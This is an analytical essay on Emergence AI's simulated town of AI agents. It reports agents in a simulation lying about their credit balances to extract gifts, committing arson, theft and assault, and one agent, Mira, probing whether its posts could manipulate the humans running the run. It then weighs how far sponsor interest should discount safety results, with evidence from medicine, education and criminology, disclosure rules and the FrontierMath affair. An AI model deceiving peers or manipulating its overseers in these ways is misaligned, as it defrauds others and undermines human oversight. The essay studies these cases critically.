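In most of the 18 verified deceptions in the Claude world, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, while the credit ledger showed that it still had some. It did this in ordinary messages, so a gate on the three criminal tools would not have stopped it. A designer who foresaw this fraud could write a gate that checks the recipient's balance before a gift goes through. But that gate would cover only one kind of lie, and it would work only because the town keeps a ledger of credits.

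The figure of 18 also needs care because the researchers count each message separately, so one lie told to five agents counts as five deceptions. They say that all 29 messages flagged in the Claude world, including 11 that belonged to declared experiments on spreading false claims, came from about six episodes. A Gemini model did the initial flagging in every world and may have been more lenient towards Gemini's agents. The figure is therefore weak evidence that Claude was the least honest of the four. Still, the Claude world, which had no crimes, had some misconduct that the recommended remedy would probably miss, and the blog post does not mention it.

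A gate against forbidden acts would not have saved the agents in the GPT-5-mini world either, because they died from failing to look after themselves. It also would not have stopped the blog post's most dramatic episode, in which an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, since the town's rules allowed both the vote and the result.

### The prompts and the tools

The researchers write that they included the criminal tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas", and a study of rule-breaking needs rules that agents can break. But the prompt also gave agents reasons to break them.

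Besides energy, each agent had a need called Influence. The prompt listed several ways to restore it, such as writing good blog posts and getting proposals accepted. Another was to "assert social dominance through physical interactions", with punching and intimidating as the first two examples. The prompt then described physical violence as criminal. An agent that punched somebody was therefore following one part of its instructions and disobeying another.

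The instructions for the other two crimes were similarly mixed. The prompt explained how to steal credits, then called theft illegal, risky and "not recommended". The arson tool's description called arson an extreme crime, then told the agent to use the tool "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could easily interpret this as permission to play a vengeful character.

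Some roles pushed in the same direction. The prompt told the conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations listed among the methods, and told the intelligence specialist to "take what you can". In the Grok world's published log, the intelligence specialist punches the mediator on the first day, and the mediator hits back, saying "punch the complacency out!" The mediator's role description calls complacency the enemy, so the agent seems to have been following its role.

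These instructions cannot explain the differences between models, because Claude's agents had the same roles and committed no crimes. In the mixed world, the mediator ran on Gemini and has only three recorded violations, so being told to use confrontation was not enough on its own to cause many violations. The instructions do affect what the totals mean. The 683 crimes took place in a town whose prompt offered violence as a way to meet a need, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent in an accounts department would break a rule. The blog post's description of agents getting round guardrails is also misleading for these acts, because the agents broke written rules by calling tools that the designers had given them, and the software allowed those calls.

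Two reported rules seem to be missing from the agents' instructions. The paper and the blog post both list deception and resource hoarding among the explicit prohibitions, but the published prompts and the town's original constitution mention neither. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers define deception as conduct that breaks no explicit rule. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, and Verdict both reported that the rules banned deception. On a related point, Gizmodo wrote that the experiment did not seem to define a crime. The paper does define it, but the blog post does not.

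All this could be found only because the researchers released the prompts, the configuration and the logs. They deserve credit for that and for checking their own numbers. They also used the lower figures, which a company interested only in alarming its customers would not have done. Their automated classifier flagged 1,018 violations in the Gemini world, but they used the count of successful criminal acts, which was smaller. Of 28 deceptions flagged in the mixed world, they kept the 12 they could confirm.

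### How the claims change between the paper, the blog post and the interview

The company makes its most careful claims in the paper and its strongest ones in the blog post and the interview with Mishra.

| Subject | Paper | Blog post | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the worlds differed | Offers illustrations, not causal claims about the models | Repeats the disclaimer, after drawing five broad conclusions | The model "played a major role", though other factors matter |
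| Claude in the mixed world | One agent committed three violations | Claude-based agents "adopted coercive tactics" | Agents can change when they interact with other systems |
| Monitoring | Early warning looks feasible | Monitoring and intervening may be too slow | Recommends strong monitoring and human oversight |
| The remedy | Gates are one layer of four | Verified architectures "must" become a foundation | No amount of model-level guardrails will prevent unpredictability |

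The paper is not entirely consistent about causes. It defines the crime measure so that a high count is a sign that the model, not the environment, is responsible. Nitta's answer in the interview is a fair reading of the design, since only the model varied. His statement about guardrails is much harder to defend. The experiment varied model-level guardrails only in the sense that each company had trained its model differently, and one of those models committed no crimes.

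The disagreement about monitoring matters because monitoring competes with formal verification for the same customers. In the blog post, the company argues that agent societies reach sudden tipping points, so an operator who waits for signs of trouble may act too late. But in the paper, it reports that the worlds had visibly diverged within the first week. The Grok world collapsed in four days, and five of its agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. An operator who stopped the run at the first violation would have acted days before the collapse.

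The Grok agents turned violent within a few hours, which weakens the claim that such behaviour needs a long experiment to appear. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported the researchers' explanation that models committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

The blog post also describes how Mira began testing whether its posts on the public billboard could manipulate the humans running the simulation. The company says it did not explicitly program this awareness of the simulation's limits, and it cites behaviour of this kind immediately before recommending formal verification. However, Mira's role in the prompt was to run social experiments, spread strategic information and influence other agents' behaviour. Every agent's prompt also included a promise of secrets "in Emergence World and beyond". Experimenting on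 humans was apparently Mira's own idea, but it was close to what its instructions already asked for.

#### The evidence for drift

The blog post's first broad conclusion is that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. As evidence, the post says that Claude's agents were peaceful on their own but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed world. According to the paper, only one of the two Claude agents did this, the risk researcher Kade. On the tenth day, after the Gemini agent Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none.

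The researchers contrast Kade's three violations in the mixed world with a clean record over 1,826 actions in the Claude world, but this comparison is weak evidence. By a rough calculation, Kade's rate in the mixed world would produce about 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions on average, and none about a quarter of the time. If the three violations count as one episode, a clean record would be more likely than not, even if Kade hadn't changed. The record of all ten agents in the Claude world strengthens the contrast, but nobody there was burning down homes. Kade's acts seem better described as retaliation against an arsonist than as learning bad norms.

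Grok's agents changed more, and in the opposite direction, breaking rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived together and 0.4% in the mixed world. Gemini's rate also fell, from 5.3% to 4.2%, while GPT-5-mini's barely changed. In the paper, the researchers report the fall for Grok and suggest that calmer neighbours restrained its agents. The blog post features Claude prominently and includes only a remark that mixing models may partly limit escalation.

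Grok's improvement is also hard to interpret, because the mix of roles changed too. In the mixed world, Grok ran the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist, while Gemini ran the mediator and the resource strategist, whose instructions include destabilising rivals. The researchers say that violations follow the model and not the role, citing the 3.6% violation rate in Kade's role when Grok ran it. That is useful evidence, but it covers only one of the ten roles. A developer with a stake in the result could have used these data to claim either that badly behaved agents make others worse or that well-behaved agents make others better. Only the first claim makes isolated safety tests look dangerous and an extra layer of protection look urgent.

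#### Why the mixed world has two crime totals

The blog post reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and the company does not explain the difference. The two documents may use different runs, but both report three survivors in the mixed world and identical voting figures for the Claude world. One count may include failed attempts. Differing definitions of crime seem less likely to explain the gap, because the breakdown has the lower total even though it includes Kade's threat, which the official measure of crime leaves out.

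The paper contains a second discrepancy. The breakdown lists 28 arsons for Flora, but the account of the episode with Kade lists 56. Adding the missing 28 brings the total to only 265.

Either total gives the same ranking of the worlds, but the drift comparison could change. Grok's rate of 0.4% is based on only ten violations. If Grok's agents had committed all 115 missing crimes, their rate would be about 5.5% and the improvement would disappear. That is unlikely, because two Gemini agents committed 91% of the violations in the breakdown. Anyone citing the figure should still count the entries in the released logs first.

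### What the press passed on

An online list of press coverage of Emergence AI's experiment has about 40 items, from Fortune and the BBC to newspapers in Italy, Greece and Brazil. Most of the headlines are about Grok, crime or the collapse of a simulated society. The only headline that mentions safeguards is "Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds", which ran on Verdict and MSN.

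Coverage that included the recommendation tended to make it look like a result, as one headline did. The study compared no safeguards, so it did not find what that headline reports. Verdict's story opens with the need for formal verification and describes the company as a builder of agents and orchestration systems for businesses, so a careful reader might guess that the company has an interest in the recommendation. The later interview is more informative, since Nitta himself describes the company's approach and its pilots, and Mishra asks him how he can be sure that the models caused the differences.

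Angelo ended the Fortune article with the company's sentence about formally verified architectures. The article calls Emergence an "enterprise AI startup" but does not mention that it offers this kind of product. It also cites a Deloitte survey in which only 21% of companies reported mature governance for agents. The survey independently supports the view that businesses are unprepared, but not any particular solution. In September, 杨 described the company as a start-up that helps small businesses build applications with AI, which gives no hint of its interest in verification.

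### A checklist for the next report

1. Find the runs with the remedy and the runs without it. If there are none, treat the recommendation as an opinion and look for evidence elsewhere.
2. Write down what the experimenters did vary, and ask whether changing that would be a simpler remedy.
3. Go through the reported behaviours one at a time and decide which of them the remedy could have stopped.
4. Read the full prompt and the descriptions of the tools. Look for instructions that reward the forbidden act, and check that the agents received every rule they are supposed to have broken.
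5. Count the agents and separate episodes behind each headline claim, and look for changes in the opposite direction.
6. Compare the totals in the paper with those in the blog post. If they differ and the logs are public, recount them.
7. Where the paper, the publicity and the interviews disagree, rely on the version that the published data support, which will often be the most cautious one.

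## Deciding how far to discount the result

A company's interest in selling a safeguard does not make the safeguard any worse. If a seller of runtime gates argues that an agent with access to a bank account needs one, the argument is exactly as good as if a charity had made it. Anyone who rejects it because of the seller's business commits the ad hominem fallacy, attacking the speaker instead of the argument. On this view, readers should ignore who paid for an experiment and examine the experiment itself.

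This objection is right whenever the reader can check everything the conclusion depends on. A mathematical proof is the clearest case. The proofs that Ciliberto and colleagues require from agents are just as good if a hijacked agent wrote them. Open data can come close. If a developer releases all its logs and the code that counted the violations, a sceptic can repeat the count, and the developer's motives don't affect whether the total is right.

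Most experiments depend on choices that outsiders cannot see. A company may have tried six scenarios and published the one in which agents behaved worst, and readers could not learn about the other five from the logs of that scenario. Emergence AI released much more than most developers do, but readers still have to take its word about the runs it did not publish. When readers have to rely on a developer's word, it is reasonable to ask what the developer has to gain.

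A reader should discount only the parts of a report that have to be taken on trust. Someone who has counted the violations again has no reason to discount the reported number. But readers should discount the claim that a safeguard works if the developer does not say how many versions it tried first, or on how many test sets. A reader with only an hour can also use the developer's interests to decide which parts to check.

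### How much difference an interest makes in other fields

Medicine has the largest body of evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find the sponsor's product effective. If 50% of other studies favoured a product, about 64% of company-sponsored studies would.

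This ratio measures how often the results were favourable, not how far anyone exaggerated them. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 of the papers examined the size of the benefit, but reported it too differently for the reviewers to combine the findings. The ratio may also partly reflect companies' good judgment, since they have every reason to pay for trials of the drugs most likely to succeed.

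Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias do not explain the difference. Reviewers use these checks to look for known faults, such as doctors knowing which patients had received the drug. A reader who finds nothing wrong with a sponsored study's methods therefore cannot assume that sponsorship had no effect on the result. This is a problem for the advice to ignore the sponsor and examine the experiment, because trained reviewers in medicine did examine the experiments and still could not find the cause.

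Research on education comes closer to the case of a company that tests its own remedy. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education archive meant to help schools choose products. Of these studies, 96 were independent and 73 had some connection with the people who made or sold the programme, according to *The dark side of education research*, a 2019 Hechinger Report article about a draft of the paper.

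Wolf and colleagues compared studies of the same programme and found that effects were on average 1.7 times as large in developers' studies as in independent ones, after adjusting for other differences between the studies. A programme that raised pupils' scores by 5 points in independent studies would raise them by about 8.5 in the developer's. In the draft, which had both kinds of study for 18 programmes, the effects were about 1.8 times as large.

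Sloppy research probably isn't the whole explanation, because experts select the studies in the archive for their quality. Wolf and colleagues also counted a study as the developer's if the developer had paid someone else to do it. An AI company that hires an outside evaluator may therefore have the same problem as one that uses its own staff.

#### How the gap can arise

Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to withhold disappointing results. Independent researchers usually have funding from a government or foundation, which expects a report whatever the outcome. Developers have no such obligation, and Rebecca Wolf told The Hechinger Report that they probably "brand a failed trial a 'pilot' and file it away." She thought there were some cases of fraud, but that most developers believed in their products and wanted a study that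 showed those products at their best.

Developers can also influence which cases are counted. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, recalled a study that left out struggling pupils who had not finished the programme but kept the struggling pupils in the comparison group, which made the programme look better than it was. An experiment on agents would have the same fault if the developer dropped runs in which its gate made an agent crash but kept all the crashed runs without a gate.

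The choice of test matters at least as much. Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were roughly twice as large when the experimenters made the test themselves as when they used an independent one. EdCentral describes a later review of 1,553 results from 373 studies, in which the average effect was also larger when the test's makers had a possible stake in the programme.

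Slavin and Madden (2011), in *Measures inherent to treatments in program effectiveness reviews*, found much larger effects on tests of material that only the pupils in the programme had studied than on tests of material that both groups had studied. The pupils in the programme may well have learned the extra material, but their scores could easily mislead a head teacher who wants better readers.

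The equivalent for agents is a test set built by the company that sells the monitor. Its engineers will naturally include the kinds of failure they had in mind when they designed the product. A buyer should therefore probably expect Watcher to score below the 93% Apollo reported on somebody else's test set, even if Apollo made every decision in good faith.

#### When nobody is selling anything

Criminologists have found a similar pattern in programmes meant to prevent reoffending. *To develop and test* (Sherman, 2006) describes an analysis of 300 randomised trials by Anthony Petrosino and Haluk Soydan, in which the largest effects were reported by evaluators who had the most influence over how the programme ran, including those who had developed it. Of the 12 earlier analyses that Petrosino and Soydan reviewed, 11 had also found larger effects when evaluators were involved in the programme.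 Sherman also cites a review of 62 evaluations of treatment for sex offenders, in which programmes looked almost twice as effective when the evaluator had helped design or deliver them.

Most crime-prevention programmes earn their inventors no licence fees, so money cannot be the main explanation here. Psychotherapy researchers describe a related tendency, called researcher allegiance, in which trials comparing two therapies tend to find better results for the one the researchers already preferred. Results from a researcher who believes in a remedy may therefore need discounting even if the researcher earns nothing from it.

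The pattern has exceptions. In experiments on policing, for example, closer involvement by the researchers does not seem to go with larger effects.

### Bias or better delivery

Developers can reasonably argue instead that they run their own programmes better. They know which steps matter, train the staff, and notice when somebody skips a session. If they are right, the developer's figure is accurate when the programme is delivered properly, and the independent figure is accurate when it isn't.

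Friedrich Lösel and Martin Schmucker, who reviewed the sex-offender programmes, preferred this explanation. Programmes with an affiliated author also scored higher on separate measures of whether staff had followed the design. Sherman admits that a cynic could say authors put a favourable gloss on those measures too, and says the available data cannot settle the matter. His admission is more credible because he has an interest of his own. He has developed and tested programmes himself, and he wrote the article to oppose funders who wanted to separate the two jobs.

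Wolf and colleagues compared studies of the same programme, so better programmes can't explain the developers' better results. The developers could still have delivered the programmes better.

Other evidence does separate the explanations, because delivery is over before anyone analyses the data. Better delivery cannot explain why developers would hide disappointing studies more often. It also cannot explain why the review by Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others, since running a trial well should not make its findings harder to describe. The ratio was 0.83, but it rests on only six papers and its confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.98, so the true difference could be small.

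The histories of a few programmes also help in deciding how far to discount a result. Straight Talk on Evidence, a site that examines evaluations of social programmes, discusses CRISS, a reading programme. An early 18-week study found a benefit, but a larger trial with an independent test did not. The developer trained the teachers in the larger trial, so it is hard to blame that result on outsiders who did not understand the programme.

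More often, other things change along with the developer's involvement. Schools Week compared two trials of IPEELL, a writing programme in English schools, and the later one had less encouraging results. An American developer of the method had trained the teachers in the original trial, while the trainers in the later one had never seen the programme in use. But the later trial also had ten times as many pupils, and it measured the effect on all of them, whereas the original looked only at those with low marks. Pupils with low marks who used the programme for two years did make more progress than similar pupils who did not. We can't work out from these two trials how much the developer's absence mattered.

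The dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to buy a safeguard than it does to researchers. If the developer's figure is biased, the benefit is smaller than it looks. If the figure is accurate but depends on the developer's engineers, a customer without them will not get the same benefit. Either way, the customer should expect something nearer to the independent figure. The exception is a customer who will pay the developer to install and maintain the product, who needs to know which explanation is right.

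Better delivery by the developer is a serious possibility for agents too. A runtime gate is the same program whoever runs it, but somebody has to write its conditions. Reddy and colleagues fitted their gates to one airline's policy, and a customer with less skill or patience could write much worse ones.

#### Biased outsiders

All these comparisons treat the independent result as the correct one. Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, object to that assumption. They were replying to the criminologist Manuel Eisner, who wanted reviewers to look for signs of bias in favour of success. Eisner had listed four programmes that did well in the developers' trials and badly in independent ones. Sherman and Strang argue that reviewers should also look for bias against success, because an outsider may gain more attention by discrediting a popular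 programme than by confirming that it works. An outsider who depends on a government department for the next contract may also feel pressure to approve of its policy.

Their main example is a 1970s experiment on police patrols in Kansas City, whose evaluators reported that the amount of patrolling made no difference to crime. Robbery did change substantially, but the experiment covered only 15 patrol areas, too few for the change to be statistically significant. About twenty years later, a trial in 110 high-crime locations found that the amount of patrolling did make a difference.

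The example is weaker than Sherman and Strang suggest. The evaluators read too much into a small study, which people do even when they don't want a particular result, and Sherman was an author of the larger trial that overturned it. But the general point seems right. A tester described as independent is independent of the developer, but may have other interests. An evaluator whose business depends on finding dangerous agents, or a journalist who wants a story about a failed safeguard, has a reason to be too harsh on a product.

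### How much of this carries over to AI

No one seems to have measured a developer effect for agent-control experiments. Measuring it would require a set of safeguards that both their developers and outsiders had tested, like the 18 programmes in the education study. Few agent safeguards have had even one outside test. Outside researchers who retested published defences for language models have often found them much weaker than first reported, although many of those defences came from academics with nothing to sell.

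There is better evidence about how much developers' design choices can change the result. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, two defensible choices about the agents' instructions changed the violation rate about ninefold. This does not show that any developer has exploited such choices, but it suggests that the possible bias is at least as large as in education, where developers have to work with real pupils in existing schools.

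Other features of the field support a smaller discount. An outsider can often repeat an experiment on agents in a few days if the developer releases the code, whereas a school trial takes a year or more. A developer who expects someone to repeat the experiment has a strong reason to be careful. The discount should therefore depend on how much the developer has released, which a figure borrowed from medicine or education can't reflect.

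### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief given new evidence, can show how much a conflict of interest might matter. The inputs in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a safeguard works. If it works, any competent tester has a 90% chance of producing a favourable report. If it doesn't, a disinterested tester has a 10% chance of producing one by mistake, and the company that sells the safeguard has a 60% chance of producing one.

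Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 safeguards like this one work. Disinterested testers would write favourable reports on 270 of the 300 that work and 70 of the 700 that don't. Of these 340 favourable reports, 270 are correct, so a reader who sees one should be about 79% confident that the safeguard works. The sellers would also write favourable reports on 270 that work, but on 420 that don't, so only about 39% of their 690 favourable reports would be correct.

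As a formula, with *f* for the chance of a favourable report on a safeguard that does not work:

belief afterwards = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *f*)

A company could reach a value of 60% for *f* without running a single dishonest test. If each test of a useless safeguard has a 10% chance of a favourable result, a company that runs nine independent tests has about a 61% chance of getting at least one. It then only has to publish that test and describe the other eight as pilots.

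In the example, the sellers produce about twice as many favourable reports as the disinterested testers, which is a larger difference than the ratio of 1.27 found for drug and device studies. At a ratio of 1.27, the sellers would produce about 432 favourable reports instead of 690, and the reader's belief would rise to about 63%.

| Who recommends the safeguard | Value of *f* | Belief afterwards |
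|---|---|---|
| Disinterested tester | 10% | 79% |
| Seller, with the ratio from drug and device studies | 23% | 63% |
| Seller, in the main example | 60% | 39% |
| Anyone whose study did not test the safeguard | 90% | 30% |

The last row covers studies like Emergence World. If an experiment does not include the safeguard, its author is just as likely to recommend the safeguard whether or not it works, so the recommendation should leave the reader's estimate at 30%. This is true of disinterested authors as well.

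Nobody knows which value of *f* is right for agent-control experiments. Drug trials have regulators and settled methods, and experiments on agents have little of either, which is a reason to think 23% is too low. A report that was pre-registered, or published with all its code and logs, would merit a lower value than one that was neither. Two readers who disagree about a report can at least use the formula to find out whether they disagree about the safeguard or about the company.

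The reader can also estimate how much a further report would add. Suppose the seller's report left the reader 39% confident, and a disinterested tester then also reports success. If the two testers' mistakes are unrelated, the reader should be about 85% confident. A second favourable report from the seller would add much less, and almost nothing if the seller used the same test set, since any fault in the set would affect both reports.

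Whether 39% is enough depends on what the reader plans to do. A business that can install a gate in an afternoon and remove it if it causes trouble might reasonably try it. But 39% is much too low for a business that intends to give its agents access to customers' accounts because the gate is there.

### Results that hurt their author

People tend to believe a damaging admission more readily than a boast. American courts apply the same idea when they make an exception to the hearsay rule for statements against the speaker's own interest. By this reasoning, a seller's report that its own safeguard failed should be more convincing than the same report from anyone else.

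The arithmetic supports this only if sellers are less likely than other testers to overlook a safeguard that works. The main example assumes they are equally likely. Its sellers would report failure for 30 of the 300 safeguards that work and 280 of the 700 that don't, so a seller's report of failure would lower the reader's belief that a safeguard works from 30% to about 10%. A disinterested tester's report would lower it further, to about 5%.

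A company that gets a disappointing result will probably look hard for a bug in the test, adjust the settings and try again. If this leads it to report failure for only 6 of the 300 safeguards that work, a reader who sees it report a failure should put the chance that the safeguard works at only about 2%. Bad news from a seller is especially credible because the seller had both the motive and the opportunity to find any mistake that would have rescued the product. A company that ran one quick test and published whatever came out deserves credit for honesty, but its result is no more likely to be correct than an outsider's.

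Sherman and Strang give an example from their own work on restorative justice conferences, in which offenders meet the people they have harmed. Across four trials that they evaluated themselves in Canberra, the average effect on reconvictions over two years was zero. Across eight trials in Britain and Indianapolis that outsiders evaluated, reconvictions fell by 0.19 standard deviations, a small but statistically clear improvement. Sherman and Strang also looked for harm, and found that arrests of Aboriginal offenders rose by more than 300% after assignment to conferences, with no such rise among those who went to court instead. None of the outside evaluators reported a similar check.

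This is good evidence that people who develop a programme can be tougher on it than outsiders are, but weaker evidence about restorative justice, because the trials differed in other ways. The conferences in Canberra replaced prosecution, and the police there kept changing the people in charge. Sherman and Strang also say that they saw themselves as independent evaluators at the time. If so, the result may not have been against their interest.

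The outside evaluation was not wholly independent either. Joanna Shapland, who evaluated the seven British trials, had measured how many offenders were convicted again. After reading a draft, Sherman suggested that she also count how often they were convicted again, and that analysis produced the headline result of 27% fewer reconvictions. The count may well be the better measure, but a reader who saw only the words "independent evaluation" would not know that a developer had proposed it.

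An admission also deserves no extra weight if the author gains from it in some other way. Anthropic's blackmail study, for example, made its product look bad but helped its policy case. A company may help sell this year's product by reporting that last year's failed, or it may admit a small weakness so that readers trust a much larger claim.

Reddy and colleagues audited their own gates and reported that one was usually wrong and one worked well. Their admission of the failure is a reason to think they assessed each gate honestly, and so to trust the favourable result more than usual. It is not evidence of whether the successful gate would do as well at another airline.

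## Writing and reading a disclosure

To decide how far to discount a result, a reader has to know what the developer stood to gain and what it left out. The authors could write this down in half an hour, while an outsider may need an afternoon to piece together some of it. Only the authors know the rest, such as how many runs they never published.

### What a disclosure should contain

Suppose a company that sells monitoring software finds that coding agents delete files they were told to leave alone, and recommends monitoring as the remedy. The table contrasts vague answers with ones a reader could use. All the details are invented.

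| Question | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid, and in what form? | "Industry partners supported this work." | "Our company paid all the costs, except that one model developer gave us $40,000 of free model use." |
| Who designed, ran and analysed the study? | "The team carried out the study." | "Our research staff did all three. A product manager suggested two of the scenarios." |
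| Who gains from the finding and from the remedy? | "The authors work at the company." | "We have sold a monitor since March 2025, and monitoring is the remedy we recommend." |
| What do the authors own? | "Some authors may hold equity." | "All four authors hold share options, and one is a founder." |
| Who could have stopped or changed the report? | "The company reviewed the paper." | "Our chief executive could have stopped it, and asked for one change, to the title." |
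| Which runs are missing? | "We report representative results." | "We tried nine scenarios and report five. Agents deleted no files in the other four." |

The last answer matters most because it changes the finding itself. Agents that delete files in five of nine scenarios are less alarming than agents that do so in five of five. Free access to a model matters mainly when a study compares models, since the team may not want to embarrass a supplier that it hopes will renew the access.

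Negative answers are worth including too. If a report has no mention of a veto, readers can't tell whether nobody had one or the writers didn't think to mention it. Organisations with nothing to sell should answer the same questions about the policies they support and their funders. For example, a non-profit that has campaigned for a law on monitoring agents should name the law.

It can be hard to decide which interests are relevant, and the neurology journal ACNR defines them broadly. Under its *Author Disclosure*, someone who writes about high blood pressure should declare ties to every maker of blood-pressure drugs, even if the article mentions none of the drugs. By that standard, anyone who reports that agents break rules should declare ties to sellers of any safeguard, even if the report recommends nothing. *Declaration of competing interests*, from the science editors' association EASE,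 also lists planned patents and unpaid leadership of an advocacy group. Both are relevant in this field, where many products are still plans and many researchers also campaign.

A disclosure can also be so long that readers miss the important line. The authors should put the interest that bears on their recommendation first. They should also repeat it wherever they repeat the recommendation, including in the blog post and the press release, because most people who hear about a study never open the paper.

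### What the rules require

Medical journals have the most demanding rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes a disclosure form that its member journals require and other journals may adopt. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* counts employment, shares, options and patents as financial relationships, and adds that "academic competition, and intellectual beliefs" may be conflicts. Published articles should state the sponsor's role in the design, analysis and writing, whether the sponsor restricted publication, and whether the authors had access to the data. ICMJE considers it misconduct to deliberately omit information that the form asks for.

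In January, ICMJE (2026) strengthened its rules on data, stating that "All authors should have the ability to review the data supporting study results." It also told authors not to list funders that contributed nothing to the work, because this would be misleading. For example, a company's study could look more independent than it was if the authors also listed a national science agency that had paid for something else.

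Studies of agents seldom appear in medical journals. The nearest equivalents are the large machine-learning conferences, whose disclosure rules have an important gap here. NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors whose papers are accepted to declare third-party support for the work, including donated hardware and cloud computing. They must also declare any broadly relevant financial relationship from the previous 36 months, however small. But if an author lists an organisation as a primary affiliation, "it is not necessary to include it in the declaration."

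An employer that pays for its own staff's research is not a third party either. Six employees of a company could therefore write a paper recommending its product and truthfully declare nothing, as long as they had no other income or support. The NeurIPS statement does not mention shares, so an author who held some in the company might reasonably conclude that those were exempt too.

Another weakness is that reviewers judge the paper without seeing the declaration. NeurIPS (2026) asks for it in the final version, after acceptance, and submissions are anonymous and leave out acknowledgements. The "Conflicts of Interest" section of the conference handbook covers ties between authors and reviewers, such as having written a paper together. A conference could keep submissions anonymous, which stops reviewers from favouring famous laboratories, and still require an unsigned sentence saying that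 an author's employer sells the kind of safeguard the paper recommends.

Two other leading conferences have different rules. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* says authors "must disclose any financial or other substantive conflicts of interest" during submission if people could reasonably think these influenced the work. An employer's product seems to qualify. ICML also tells authors to keep acknowledgements and grant numbers out of the version reviewers see. ICLR only encourages an ethics statement "where appropriate" and lists conflicts and sponsorship among the suggested topics, so authors who see no problem can leave the statement out.

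Other outlets, including those where developers most often publish experiments on agents, usually don't require a disclosure. The preprint server arXiv, which hosts the Emergence World paper, does not make authors state their competing interests. No general rule requires such a statement on a company's blog or in a system card, the document in which a model developer describes its tests of a new model. American advertising rules make people disclose that a company is paying them to praise its product, but a company that praises its own product on its own website has no such payment to disclose.

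### The Emergence World paper

The paper's title page lists six authors, their employer and their email addresses. The paper and its appendices, the blog post, and a June 2026 copy of the project's GitHub page contain no statement about funding or competing interests.

The company openly put its name on all three documents, and no rule required it to add anything. But an affiliation is a poor substitute for a disclosure, because it shows where the authors work but not what their employer sells or what they own. A junior engineer on a fixed salary and a founder who could become rich if the company succeeds would have the same affiliation. Two of the six authors are founders. Emergence AI's *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on* lists Satya Nitta as co-founder and executive chairman, and Ravi Kokku as co-founder and chief technology officer. The company also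 has investors to satisfy, having raised more than $97 million by late 2024, when VentureBeat reported the launch of its Orchestrator, a product for managing agents.

The line also omits how long the company has been committed to the remedy. In a June 2025 press release for a product called CRAFT, about nine months before the published runs began, Emergence AI quoted Nitta promising customers "dynamic, self-verifying agent workflows". "Self-verifying" may mean much less than formal proof, but the company was evidently selling some kind of verification before it ran the experiment. The company also believes in the remedy. According to its leadership page, it grew out of the conviction that the main challenge in computing "is not capability, it's control", and its research lab wants to "make verification-native autonomy the default paradigm".

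Emergence AI also has a less obvious interest in the simulation platform itself. On its GitHub page, the company allows free use of its material for non-commercial research and invites enquiries about commercial licences. It could therefore gain from the paper's main argument, that short tests miss dangers which only long simulations reveal, even if nobody bought a verified agent. The licence also forbids using the material to evaluate models for commercial purposes, so a competitor would probably need the company's permission to test its own safeguard in the same town.

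A good disclosure would also answer practical questions about run selection and data access. In the paper, Emergence AI does not explain who chose the representative run for each world, or how. It says it is releasing the logs, but the June copy of the GitHub page still listed the full record of tool calls as "Coming Soon". Anyone planning to recount the crimes would need to check first which data are available.

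A statement of about 100 words could cover most of this:

> Emergence AI paid for this study, and its employees designed, ran and analysed it. The company sells agent systems that it describes as formally verified, so it would gain if businesses adopted the safeguards we recommend. Satya Nitta and Ravi Kokku co-founded the company, and *all six* authors hold shares or options in it. Its management *could* have stopped publication. We ran each world *N* times and report one run of each, which we chose because *reason*. No world used formal verification, so the study does not show that this method would have prevented the violations. Our recommendation rests on other research and our own judgment.

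The company would have to fill in or correct the words in italics and confirm the first sentence, which is probably true but which the authors do not state. The statement should also mention any free or discounted use of a model that its developer supplied, because the study makes one company's model look much better behaved than another's.

The sentence about formal verification is unusual in a disclosure, which normally covers only money and relationships. It belongs there because the company's interest and the gap in the evidence concern the same claim. Without that sentence, a reader who learns only that the company sells verified systems might doubt the crime counts, which are the better-supported part of the study.

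### FrontierMath

A vague disclosure can be almost as unhelpful as none. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics for AI models, with several hundred unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. The original paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with fewer than 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark.

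In January 2025 a contractor on the project complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder. He also revealed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and had promised verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch then published *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark*, explaining that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems.

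The December acknowledgment was true but mentioned only "support". To interpret the 25% score, readers needed to know that OpenAI, which reported it, also owned the questions and had most of the answers. The mathematicians had a different reason to want this information, since some might have refused to write problems for OpenAI.

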